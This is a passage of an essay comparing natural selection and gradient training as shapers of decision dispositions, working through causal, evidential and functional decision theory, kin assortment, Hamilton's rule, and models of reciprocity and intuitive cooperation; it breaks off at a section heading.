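# Disanalogies between natural selection and gradient training in shaping decision dispositions

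## The argument from human evolution and the ideas it uses

A decision disposition is what a system tends to do in a given type of choice, whatever theory of choice it professes. Natural selection shaped these dispositions in humans. Gradient training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve its performance, shapes them in present-day AI systems. People who think about AI sometimes draw an analogy between the two. Evolution seems to have rewarded cooperation, yet humans who think explicitly about a one-off dilemma often conclude that they should defect, so an AI system might also come to use a rule of choice other than the one its training rewards. The strength of this inference depends on how similar the two processes are, and they differ in at least three ways. Natural selection works on genomes that build learners, our ancestors met the same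 partners repeatedly, and gradient updates act directly on the network that makes the choices.

### A dilemma against a copy

The theories of choice at issue come apart most clearly in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a game that an agent plays once against a copy of itself. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move, and each cares only about its own payoff. To cooperate is, in effect, to pay 1 so that the other player receives 2. The agent's payoffs are then:

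| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* counts only causal dependence between acts and the probabilities of outcomes, not merely evidential dependence. The agent's move has no causal effect on the copy's move, so a CDT agent assigns some probability q to the copy cooperating and holds q fixed while it compares its options. Cooperating is worth q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, and defecting is worth 2q. Defecting is worth exactly 1 more whatever q is, so the CDT agent defects, the copy does the same, and both get 0.

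Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the copy is exact, the two players always match, so only the outcomes worth 1 and 0 can occur. Cooperating indicates the outcome worth 1, so the EDT agent cooperates. EDT can also favour cooperation when the copy is inexact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general rule, which is to weight each payoff by the probability of the other player's move given one's own. Let c be the probability that the two moves match, whichever move the agent makes. Cooperating is then worth 2c − 1 and defecting 2(1 − c), so EDT favours cooperation when c is above 3/4. At c = 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2; at c = 0.6, these values are reversed.

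The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the disagreement to an earlier step, the choice of which states can be column headings in a table like the one above. Everyone agrees that these states should be independent of the agent's acts. Requiring probabilistic independence gives EDT, while requiring causal independence gives CDT. "The copy cooperates" is causally but not probabilistically independent of the agent's act, so only CDT allows it as a heading.

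Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, raises the same conflict with a predictor in place of the copy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives the usual version. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. The opaque box holds a million dollars if a highly accurate predictor predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, and taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more whatever the opaque box holds, so CDT recommends taking both. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time, an agent who takes only the opaque box can expect $900,000 and an agent who takes both can expect $101,000, so EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. The prisoner's dilemma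 has the same structure, with the other player's cooperation corresponding to the million and one's own defection to the extra thousand, though some philosophers deny that the match is exact.

A further group, here called policy-level theories, judges rules or policies by how well they do wherever something runs or predicts them. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as though it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure operates, including in the copy and in the predictor's model. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. Agents following either theory cooperate with an exact copy and take one box, as EDT agents do, but they differ from EDT agents in Parfit's hitchhiker. In this case, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will rescue him only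 if she predicts that he will pay her once he is safe in town. When he gets there, he already knows that he has survived, so paying would neither cause anything good for him nor give him evidence of anything good. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend keeping the money. The policy-level theories recommend paying, because travellers with a policy of not paying die in the desert.

These theories have met resistance from academic philosophers. *On Functional Decision Theory* is a referee's report on a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who proposed FDT. The referee found serious problems and thought the account wrong, and the journal rejected the paper. But the argument from evolution doesn't depend on any of the theories being correct, only on their recommending different acts, so that one can ask which of them a given process favours.

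### What the two processes change

In natural selection, individuals have different genomes, and the genomes of those that leave more offspring become more common. A genome guides the growth of a brain, which learns over a lifetime and makes choices. The individual's number of surviving offspring then affects how common the genome is in the next generation, but selection does not edit the brain itself.

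Gradient training adjusts a single network, whose very large number of weights determine its policy, the mapping from situations to probabilities of actions. A language model is first pretrained on text. It predicts the next fragment of a document, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual fragment more probable. Much of that text is human argument, some of it about decision theory. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Each attempt is an episode, and the model carries no memory from one episode to the next except through the updates to its weights.

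Natural selection and gradient training are both outer processes, meaning that they shape a system from outside. An outer process can follow a different decision theory from the system's inner procedure, which is how the system itself makes choices. Oesterheld (2019) describes an agent whose overseer rewards it after each act according to the overseer's own estimate of how good the act was. The overseer uses one decision theory to form the estimate, and the agent uses its own to pursue the reward. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an overseer who reasons evidentially would grade cooperation above defection, and one who counts only causal effects would grade it below, but neither grade determines how the agent itself reasons.

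### The human precedent

According to the argument from evolution, also called the human precedent, a split of this kind has already happened once. No single published text appears to state the argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction from parts found in separate sources.

1. Natural selection rewarded cooperative dispositions in humans that look non-causal: people keep promises and repay favours even when nothing further will come of it.
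2. Humans who reason explicitly about a one-shot dilemma reason causally, and conclude that they should defect.
3. So the inner procedure of humans departed from what the outer process rewarded.
4. Gradient training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter here.
5. So a trained AI system may also arrive at an inner procedure that departs from what its training rewards.

The first premise has the largest literature. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares natural selection to the driver in the desert. Parents who did not make large sacrifices for their children left few descendants, so the minds that exist today come from lines that made those sacrifices, which correspond to paying the driver. The essay adds that such acts feel like duties, which would explain why people defend them even when they can't name a benefit. *Functional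 Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also applies one of the policy-level theories to evolution and works out its implications for human behaviour.

*Newcomblike problems are the norm* describes how such problems can arise without exact copies or superhuman predictors. People's posture, voice and facial expression give away information about how they will act, and others use it to decide how to treat them. In one example, a candidate who is going to act timidly in a job interview comes across as shy from the start, and the interviewer turns against him. By causal reasoning, timidity is then his better option, because boldness would only get him laughed at, and he doesn't get the job, which is worth $100,000. A candidate who was going to be bold would have seemed confident and been hired. On this account, humans mostly do well in such situations because they have a sense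 of honour and fairness, and few ever work through the decision theory.

*Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* challenges this directly, arguing that selection for consequences in a causal universe favours agents who reason as CDT prescribes, and that this is presumably why humans reason causally. If two programs act alike except that one follows CDT in more of its decisions, whoever deploys that one should expect better results, because CDT picks the act with the best expected effects. If this is right, the second premise describes a success of selection rather than a departure from it. But the proof assumes that a program affects the world only through its outputs, and the paper grants that this is unrealistic and that CDT can fail without it. The assumption fails when an agent's copy faces the same choice, or when an agent's face reveals its intentions. The dispute therefore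 depends on how often our ancestors' choices were detectable by others, or matched those of their partners, strongly enough to matter. Selection can favour cooperation even in a single encounter if similar individuals meet more often than they would by chance.

The second premise is true of some people. CDT is the standard theory in economics, and the usual classroom treatment of the prisoner's dilemma ends in defection. Philosophers are more divided. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% favoured taking both of Newcomb's boxes, as CDT recommends, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave some other answer. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* names in its title three groups that lean towards taking one box. Anyone who treats causal reasoning as the natural human procedure has to explain why undergraduates, who have had the least training in it, favour one-boxing.

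### Disposition, theory and criterion

The step to the third premise is weaker than it looks, because the argument can conflate three things: what people tend to do (their disposition), the rule they state or defend when they reason explicitly (their endorsed decision theory), and the criterion by which the outer process makes some dispositions more common than others.

The first premise is about dispositions, while the second is mostly about the theories people endorse. A person can defend defection in a seminar and still return a stranger's wallet. Natural selection never rewarded that person's theory, but it may well have rewarded the disposition, so the example doesn't show behaviour departing from what selection rewarded. To show the departure the argument needs, one would have to show that explicit causal reasoning changes what people do when the stakes are real. Behaviour is also weak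 evidence of which theory a person holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real twins cooperate with each other in prisoner's dilemmas more often than strangers do, but nobody seems to think the evidential argument about copies is their reason, and they may cooperate simply because they like each other. A commenter on *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* made a similar point about humans in general, suggesting that selection may have left us with an ordinary decision theory and changed what we want, so that breaking a promise hurts.

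The decision theories people endorse may also be subject to their own standards. *Where do selfish values come from?* contrasts humans with idealized AI designs. Such an AI would judge its decision theory by that same theory and replace it if it fell short, whereas humans judge theirs by something harder to define, which the essay calls "normativity" or "philosophy". If so, the theory a person defends could differ greatly from anything selection acted on, even if the underlying dispositions had not failed.

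The criterion needs equal care, since an outer process can favour the acts that EDT recommends without any reasoning. Oesterheld (2018) showed in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that a learner who repeats whatever has gone well before ends up with EDT. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, such a learner has received a reward of 1 after every cooperation and 0 after every defection, so it cooperates without having any view about causes.

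The differences between evolution and training affect different steps of the argument. Repeated games and reputation threaten the first premise. Defecting gains 1 today, but if it leads partners to stop cooperating in later meetings, the defector gets 1 less in each of them. A purely causal reasoner who expects enough such meetings will cooperate. If our ancestors were usually in this situation, their cooperative dispositions only look non-causal, and selection favored nothing contrary to causal decision theory (CDT).

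Genomes build learners, which counts against the fourth premise. Selection could reach human reasoning only through genes that shape a brain, and that brain then learned much of its explicit reasoning from experience and other people. In contrast, a gradient update changes the weights that compute the choice. This might make an inner procedure less likely to diverge from the trained behavior, at least in the situations that training covers.

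Credit assignment, the rule that decides which parts of a system an outcome strengthens or weakens, also counts against the same premise. Natural selection credits an organism's whole genome at once, through its number of offspring, whereas reinforcement learning credits particular outputs in particular episodes. What reinforcement learning favours in games against copies depends on the algorithm. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied this in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* for algorithms that learn a value for each action. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, can strengthen defection against a copy when they compare each attempt with others from the same model. A system that learned to reason causally under such a rule would not have departed from its training.

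## What natural selection favours when similar individuals meet

The first premise of the human precedent is that natural selection rewarded cooperative dispositions that look non-causal. The hardest case for this premise is a single encounter, in which nobody can return a favour or build a reputation. In a simple model, every individual in a large population either always cooperates or always defects, and passes its type on to its offspring. Each plays the dilemma once, and the standard payoffs are now counted in extra offspring.

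If partners meet at random, cooperation dies out. Let x be the share of cooperators. Both types meet a cooperator with probability x, so their average payoffs are the ones the CDT agent calculated, with x in place of q, and defectors average 1 more than cooperators at every x. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007) argues in *Evolution and the Social Contract* that this leaves only two ways to explain the evolution of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Either the interaction isn't really a prisoner's dilemma, or the pairing isn't random.

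### Fitness when partners are correlated

Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, analysed selection when pairing isn't random. A type's fitness is still its average payoff over partners, but each kind of partner is now weighted by the probability of meeting it given one's own type. This is the formula of Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of EDT, with fitness in place of utility and types in place of acts. Under this formula, selection can favour a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than a rival against every possible partner. If every individual meets only its own type, selection must favour the strategy that does best against itself.

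For the standard payoffs the derivation is short. Suppose that each individual meets its own type for certain with probability r, the assortment, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Then a cooperator meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector does so with probability (1 − r)x. Their average payoffs are:

- cooperators: 2[r + (1 − r)x] − 1
- defectors: 2(1 − r)x

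Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the terms in x and leaves 2r − 1. Cooperators therefore do better whenever r is above 1/2, whether they are rare or common. This condition is equivalent to the EDT agent's threshold of a 3/4 chance that the two moves match, because at that threshold the copy's chance of cooperating is higher by 1/2 if the agent cooperates than if it defects.

To get from payoffs to change over time, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) starts from a rule for one generation: a type's next share is its current share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the population's average fitness. For small changes this becomes the replicator dynamics. In the simplest version, which leaves out the division by average fitness and so alters the speed but not the direction, the equation for cooperators is

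dx/dt = x(W_C − W̄) = x(1 − x)(2r − 1),

where W_C is the fitness of cooperators and W̄ the average fitness. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either type is rare, and the sign of 2r − 1 decides which type grows.

The table below applies the one-generation rule to a population with 10% cooperators, in which everyone has 2 offspring, plus or minus their payoff from the game.

| Assortment r | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff | Cooperators in the next generation |
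|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 5.7% |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 14.3% |

At r = 0.6, cooperators take about 55 generations to grow from 10% to 90% of the population. They spread even though each would have had one more offspring by defecting against the same partner.

Skyrms also connected the stability of such outcomes to Jeffrey's later requirement that a rational choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best on the supposition that one has settled on it. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if rare mutants can't displace it once nearly everyone follows it. According to Skyrms, a variant of ratifiability is the right generalization of evolutionary stability to correlated populations. In the game above, universal cooperation is stable at r = 0.6, because a few defectors would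 do worse than the cooperators around them, but not at r = 0.4.

### Hamilton's rule and its two readings

The condition 2r − 1 > 0 is a special case of a rule William Hamilton published in 1964. An altruistic trait spreads if R × benefit − cost is positive, where R measures how closely the giver and the receiver are related. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, derives the rule from Jeffrey's formula. In that derivation, R is the probability of meeting a cooperator given that one cooperates, minus the same probability given that one defects. In the model above, this difference is r, the benefit is 2 and the cost is 1.

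Hamilton worked through this game for siblings in 1971, with 2 added to every payoff. If cooperation comes from a rare dominant gene, a carrier's sibling has a 1/2 chance of carrying it too, so a cooperator gets 3 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 2. Defectors almost always meet other defectors and also get 2, so selection favours neither type.

This is a demanding standard for the human precedent. When helping gives the partner only twice what the helper loses, full siblings are exactly at the threshold and identical twins are the only relatives above it. Larger benefits lower the threshold, but first cousins, related by 1/8, still need a benefit more than eight times the helper's loss. Kinship can therefore explain much of the sacrifice within families, including the parents' sacrifice in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, but almost none between strangers.

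Hamilton's rule can also be interpreted without evidential reasoning. Suppose someone values a relative's offspring r times as much as their own. If helping causes a loss of 1 to the helper and a gain of 2 to the relative, the helper values that gain at 2r. A purely causal reasoner with these values therefore helps whenever 2r − 1 is positive. Such a reasoner maximizes what biologists call inclusive fitness. Skyrms shows that inclusive fitness, calculated correctly, gives the same number as ordinary expected fitness.

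Hamilton's shortcut, which adds to each payoff the partner's payoff multiplied by relatedness, can fail badly. Skyrms's example is a game between clones in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 2, a lone defector 7 and a lone cooperator 1. The shortcut turns these into 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 8 for either player in a mismatched pair, which suggests that selection would maintain a mixture of types. But clones always act alike, so cooperators always get 3, defectors always get 2, and cooperation takes over. Skyrms traces the error to multiplying relatedness by whole payoffs instead of by the differences between them. With the standard payoffs, the shortcut happens to give the right act.

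Both readings predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the spread of cooperation among relatives how they reason. Mistaken beliefs could also produce it. In simulations by Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (*Evolving useful delusions*, 2014), agents evolved false beliefs about the game's payoffs that helped them cooperate.

### Other sources of correlation

Besides kinship, similar individuals can meet by living in groups that break up and re-form. Skyrms describes a model of this by the biologist John Maynard Smith, in which mice settle at random in haystacks in autumn. They play the prisoner's dilemma and breed there for several generations, then scatter in spring when the farmers take the haystacks down. Defectors take over any haystack they share with cooperators. But haystacks that only cooperators colonize produce more mice, and if the haystacks stand for enough generations,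 cooperators can do better on average across the field.

In this model, the correlation arises during the season and depends on how many cooperators there were at the start, unlike r, which is fixed. Universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable, and the starting population determines which one results. So cooperation spreads "at any mix" only where something outside the game, such as family structure, keeps the assortment constant.

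Correlation doesn't always favour kindness either. If each type mostly meets the other type, selection can favour spite, which harms the individual but harms its partner more. Skyrms illustrates this with a game in which cooperating is always the better reply. It yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if unlike types always meet, cooperators get 1 and defectors get 2, so selection favours defectors.

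Local interaction can also help a harmful type. Some strains of *E. coli* produce a poison that kills other strains, but producing it reduces their own reproduction. In a well-stirred beaker, a few poisoners do too little damage to offset this, and the other bacteria outgrow them. On a petri dish, where bacteria stay near their neighbours, a clump of poisoners can take over. The first premise is therefore too general if it means that selection favours cooperation as such. Selection favours whatever does well given who meets whom, and who met whom among our ancestors is an empirical question about families, groups and neighbours.

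### A frequency is not a credence

Even where selection favours cooperation, its resemblance to EDT is limited. In *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober examined the more general idea that evolution resembles deliberation. Biologists often predict which trait will evolve by asking which one a rational individual would choose if it wanted as many offspring as possible. Sober called this the heuristic of personification and argued that the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample. The rational individual would defect, because defection is better whatever the partner does. But cooperation evolves if the difference between cooperators' and defectors' chances of meeting a cooperator is large enough, given how many offspring a cooperator loses and its partner gains. A review of Samir Okasha's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical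 Reviews likewise lists cooperation first among six phenomena in which adaptation and rationality diverge.

An obvious reply is to keep the imaginary individual but change its decision theory. If it uses Jeffrey's formula, with the population's pairing frequencies as its probabilities, it will choose the trait that selection favours. Sober anticipated this reply and conceded that some decision theories reject the dominance principle, which says to take an act that is better whatever the other player does. He also conceded that his conclusion may hold only if the principle is correct. A second reply keeps the dominance principle but has the individual care about inclusive fitness, as the helpful relative did above.

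With either reply, the heuristic still works as a method of prediction. But the first reply assigns the individual probabilities that a real one might not have. In *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games*, Potochnik notes that, on the traditional contrast, deliberation changes what an agent does, while selection changes the make-up of a population. Assortment is a fact about a population, whether or not anyone knows it. EDT, however, uses the agent's own credences (how probable it takes things to be), which depend on how much it knows about itself.

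A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that an agent and its copy share some rate of cooperating in situations like this one, say 30% or 80%, and that the agent isn't sure what the rate is. Once the rate is given, their two moves are independent, like two tosses of the same bent coin. The agent's own move then bears on the copy's move only by revealing something about the rate. Write m for the agent's average estimate of the rate and v for the variance of its estimates, a measure of how unsure it is. By the ordinary rules of probability, the copy cooperates

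- with probability m + v/m if the agent cooperates, and
- with probability m − v/(1 − m) if the agent defects.

The difference is v/[m(1 − m)], which plays the role that r played in the population. With the standard payoffs, it must again exceed 1/2 for cooperation to be the better choice. The denominator is the total variance of the agent's action, and v is the part that comes from the agent's uncertainty about its own cooperation rate. So an EDT agent cooperates only if this uncertainty accounts for more than half the variance.

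An agent that is certain it always makes the same move, but doesn't know which, passes easily. All of the variance comes from its ignorance of the rate, and the copy's move always matches its own. An agent that considers every cooperation rate from 0 to 100% equally likely fails, because v is 1/12 and m(1 − m) is 1/4, a ratio of only 1/3. Cooperating raises the chance that the copy cooperates from 1/3 to 2/3, so cooperating is worth 1/3 and defecting 2/3. An agent that has watched itself often enough to know that it cooperates exactly 90% of the time learns nothing more from its next move. It expects 0.8 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so by EDT's own standard it should defect, even against a perfect copy.

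If assortment (r) is 0.6, cooperators out-reproduce defectors however well each individual understands its own character. Evidential reasoners with good insight into themselves would defect in such a population and lose ground to individuals who cooperated by instinct. People who wrongly believed that every stranger thinks as they do would cooperate even where r is close to zero, and selection would eliminate them. "Evolution is evidential" is therefore true of the formula for fitness, but it doesn't imply that selection produces agents who use EDT.

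### Selection in the smoking lesion

The formula fits less well when a trait and its apparent benefit have a common cause. In the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT, a lesion causes both cancer and a craving to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. CDT recommends smoking, but EDT seems to recommend abstaining because smoking is evidence of having the lesion, even though abstaining can't remove it.

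An equation published by George Price in 1970 gives the change that selection produces in any such case. If w is an individual's number of offspring and z the value of some trait, the average of z changes over one generation by

Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of offspring and Δz the average difference in the trait between an individual's offspring and the individual itself. The first term is the covariance of trait and reproduction, and the second captures any bias in inheritance. In the prisoner's dilemma, with z = 1 for cooperators, z = 0 for defectors and exact inheritance, the second term vanishes and the covariance is x(1 − x)(2r − 1). At r = 0.6 and x = 0.1 that is 0.018. Dividing by an average of 2.1 offspring gives a gain of about 0.9 percentage points, the same as in the table.

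A covariance can arise without the trait helping or harming anyone. Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) introduced a distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" that covers this case, using a toy in which balls fall through sieves with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of them are green. There is selection of green balls, because they end up at the bottom, but selection for small size, because their size gets them through.

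Suppose now that the lesion is heritable and reduces average offspring from 10 to 6, while smoking adds 1. At first, half the population has the lesion and smokes, and the other half has no lesion and abstains. Smokers average 7 offspring and abstainers 10, so smokers fall from 50% to about 41% of the population in one generation. This is selection for being free of the lesion, and it seems to follow the evidential advice only because the lesion-free individuals are also the abstainers, so there is selection of abstainers too.

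The difference appears once a mutation separates the two traits. A mutant who smokes without having the lesion has 11 offspring and spreads. One who has the lesion and abstains has 6, the fewest of all. Eventually everyone smokes, as CDT would advise, and nobody has the lesion. Many defenders of EDT say that it also advises smoking when applied properly, because an agent who notices the craving already has the evidence of the lesion and learns nothing more by smoking. The agent that knew its cooperation rate reasoned the same way. Such self-knowledge leads an EDT agent to smoke here, but it also leads the agent to defect against a copy of itself.

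The same test can be applied to cooperation by asking whether the correlation between partners would survive a mutation that turned cooperators into defectors. Suppose first that cooperators recognise one another by a visible mark, such as a green beard. A mutant that keeps the beard but defects gets 2 from partners who still trust it, while cooperators get 1 from each other. Its descendants spread and cooperation collapses, much as the correlation between smoking and the lesion broke down. Skyrms notes that such signals can safely decay in games where cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, but the prisoner's dilemma isn't one of them.

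Correlation between kin is more robust because it comes from shared descent and not from any particular behaviour. The first mutant defector may exploit its siblings, but its offspring grow up with siblings of their own, half of whom carry the same mutation. Carriers of a gene for defection therefore end up meeting each other about as often as carriers of the gene for cooperation did.

In both cases the long-run result depends on what a heritable rule causes across all the individuals who carry it. This is closer to the policy-level theories than to EDT, because those theories recommend both cooperating with a copy and smoking. The first premise is therefore best supported for kin, since selection can favour cooperation between relatives that a selfish causal reasoner would refuse, even in a single encounter. Humans are unusual in cooperating with unrelated partners, and to explain that,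 the argument needs another source of correlation or repeated encounters between the same partners.

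## Repeated games and reputation in ancestral life and in training

Unrelated people may have cooperated because refusing had bad consequences for them, which is a simpler explanation than a correlation between their dispositions. Our ancestors mostly dealt with the same few people for years, so someone who refused to share food could expect to receive less of it later, get a bad name in the camp and perhaps be beaten. The larger the share of ancestral cooperation that causally benefited the cooperator in this way, the weaker the first premise of the human precedent becomes.

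### When a causal reasoner cooperates

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that individuals can benefit by returning favours. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, his conditions were that helping must take little from the helper and be worth a lot to the receiver, and that the two must trust each other and be likely to meet again. Robert Axelrod later held a computer tournament for strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

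Suppose a purely causal agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and knows that its partner plays tit for tat. After each round there is a chance δ of another one, so the pair plays 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. If the agent always cooperates, it gets 1 in every round, for an average total of 1/(1 − δ). If it always defects, it gets 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore better when 1/(1 − δ) is above 2, or when δ is above 1/2. The threshold is the same if the agent defects once and then returns to cooperating. It gains 1 in the round when it defects, but if there is another round, its partner retaliates and it gets −1 instead of 1. At δ = 0.9, the pair plays ten rounds on average, so always cooperating earns an average of 10, while always defecting earns 2.

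The standard payoffs are a case of the donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* defines by a cost c to the cooperator and a benefit b to the partner. The threshold for δ is c/b, here 1/2, which is also the assortment at which selection starts to favour cooperation in a single encounter. In both cases a cooperator gives up 1 and needs a better than even chance of getting 2 back. Relatives return the benefit because they share the cooperator's disposition, while a reciprocator returns it in response to the cooperation. An observer who saw only that people cooperated couldn't tell which mechanism was responsible.

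With reputation, a defector can also lose the cooperation of people who weren't involved. If a fifth of defections become known, and a known defector loses the cooperation of ten later partners, worth 1 each, a defector gains 1 and loses 2 on average. Punishment also makes defection a net loss if the defector's expected loss from it is above 1, though someone has to be willing to inflict it.

People follow this reasoning only roughly. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had students and online workers play repeated dilemmas against a computer, and told them it would cooperate until they first defected and then defect for the rest of the game. The payoffs again put the threshold at 1/2. In one student sample, first-round cooperation rose from 10% when the chance of another round was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. But only 1–3% of subjects, depending on the sample,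 played every game as the theory prescribes. Between 40% and 54% cooperated at least once after triggering the computer's permanent defection, when cooperating could only lose them money. Because their partner was a computer, these choices look more like errors than kindness. The chance of further rounds clearly influenced the subjects, but most of them can't have been calculating the best response.

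People also cooperate when they expect no future interaction. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of tipping in a restaurant abroad, in a place one never plans to visit again. The waiter isn't a relative and can't return the favour, and nobody at home will hear about the tip. A defender of the human precedent could say that such cases are the real evidence for a non-causal disposition. They could also be side effects of habits that causally benefited our ancestors in most of the situations where they used them.

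### Cooperating by habit and defecting on reflection

Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, modelled the evolution of agents that can either act on intuition or stop to deliberate. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) restated and extended the model in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*. In their main example, a cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner 4. A share p of games have future consequences, such as return favours or damage to reputation, and the rest are one-shot. In a one-shot game, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. In a game with consequences, two cooperators get 3 each, and any other combination leaves both players with 0, because later reactions cancel a defector's gain and a lone cooperator's loss.

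Intuition takes no time or attention, but it can't distinguish the two types of game, so it gives the same response in both. Deliberation identifies the type correctly but takes time and attention. The amount it takes varies from game to game and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent's genes determine its intuitive response, its response in each type of game after deliberating, and the most time and attention it will use to deliberate.

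Bear and colleagues find two strategies that rare mutants can't displace. An intuitive defector always defects and never deliberates. This strategy is stable whatever the probability p that a game has consequences, since cooperating gains nothing when nobody else does it. A dual-process cooperator cooperates by intuition but defects in one-shot games when it deliberates. In a population of dual-process cooperators, a mutant that defects by intuition loses 3 each time it acts on intuition in a game with consequences, and saves 1 each time it does so in a one-shot game. Cooperating by intuition is therefore better when 3p is greater than 1 − p, so the strategy is stable only if p exceeds 1/4.

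When both strategies are stable, selection in the model favours the one that earns more in a population split equally between them. With these payoffs, selection favours dual-process cooperators when p² + 3p > 1, which means when p is above about 0.3.

How often these agents deliberate also depends on p. Deliberating saves them 1 in one-shot games and nothing in the others, an average of 1 − p, so they deliberate whenever the effort would reduce their payoff by less than that. At p = 0.5 they deliberate in half of their games, and they still cooperate in the half of their one-shot games where deliberating would take too much effort. At p = 0.9 they cooperate in 90% of their one-shot games.

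These agents behave much like the humans in the precedent. They cooperate with strangers they will never meet again, but when they reason about a one-shot game, they conclude that they should defect. Selection rewarded both the habit, because it is beneficial on average, and the reasoning, because cooperation gains them nothing in one-shot games. A purely causal agent would choose the same combination if it had to settle its habits in advance and expected to meet partners like these. The gap between habit and reasoning is therefore not enough to show that an inner decision procedure has departed from what the outer process rewarded.

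The extended model allows deliberation to make mistakes. If it misidentifies one game in ten, an agent that deliberates may defect against someone it will meet again. With the same payoffs, the value of deliberating then falls to zero at p = 0.75, and above that point the agents cooperate in every game without thinking. Intuition can also be more accurate than the basic model assumes. If it usually identifies the type of game correctly, selection can favour agents that rely on intuition but sometimes check it. For these agents, deliberation can increase cooperation in games with consequences, because it corrects a mistaken impulse to defect.

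Whether agents cooperate by habit depends on the assumed distribution of the cost of deliberation. Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation*, showed that other distributions can produce dual-process defectors, which defect by habit and deliberate to cooperate when cooperation benefits them. According to an abstract in Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, this can happen with hump-shaped distributions, such as the normal distribution.

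An example with the payoffs above shows why. Let p be 0.2, and suppose that everyone defects by habit but deliberates whenever the cost of deliberating is below 0.6. Recognising a game with consequences is worth 3, but only if the partner recognises it too. If costs cluster tightly around 0.3, almost every partner deliberates, so deliberating is worth about 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and agents have reason to keep their threshold. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 60% of partners deliberate, so deliberating is worth 0.36. Once everyone lowers their threshold to 0.36, deliberating is worth about 0.22, and the threshold keeps falling until nobody deliberates.

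This result weakens the claim that people evolved to cooperate before they think. But it doesn't restore the human precedent, because dual-process defectors also follow the causal payoffs, in both habit and reasoning.

Myrseth and Wollbrant object to Bear and Rand's model on different grounds in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*. An altruist would still cooperate in a one-shot game after thinking about it, and would leave fewer offspring than agents who defected, so altruists would not persist in the model. Myrseth and Wollbrant take altruism to be an established fact about people. If they are right, the model omits an important part of human cooperation. But an altruist can reason causally about how to help others, so the existence of altruism wouldn't show that people have a non-causal way of choosing.

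The model also assumes that agents meet at random. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) instead places agents on networks, where they play only with their neighbours. When each agent had few neighbours, similar agents clustered together, and dual-process cooperators took over at lower values of p. They also deliberated less, because an agent that switches to defection in one-shot games gains little if its neighbours do the same. When agents had fewer than four neighbours, selection favoured cooperation at every p. Ancestral bands were also small and clustered, so assortment and repetition probably worked together, and it would be hard to tell how much each contributed to our cooperativeness.

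### Uncertainty about meeting again

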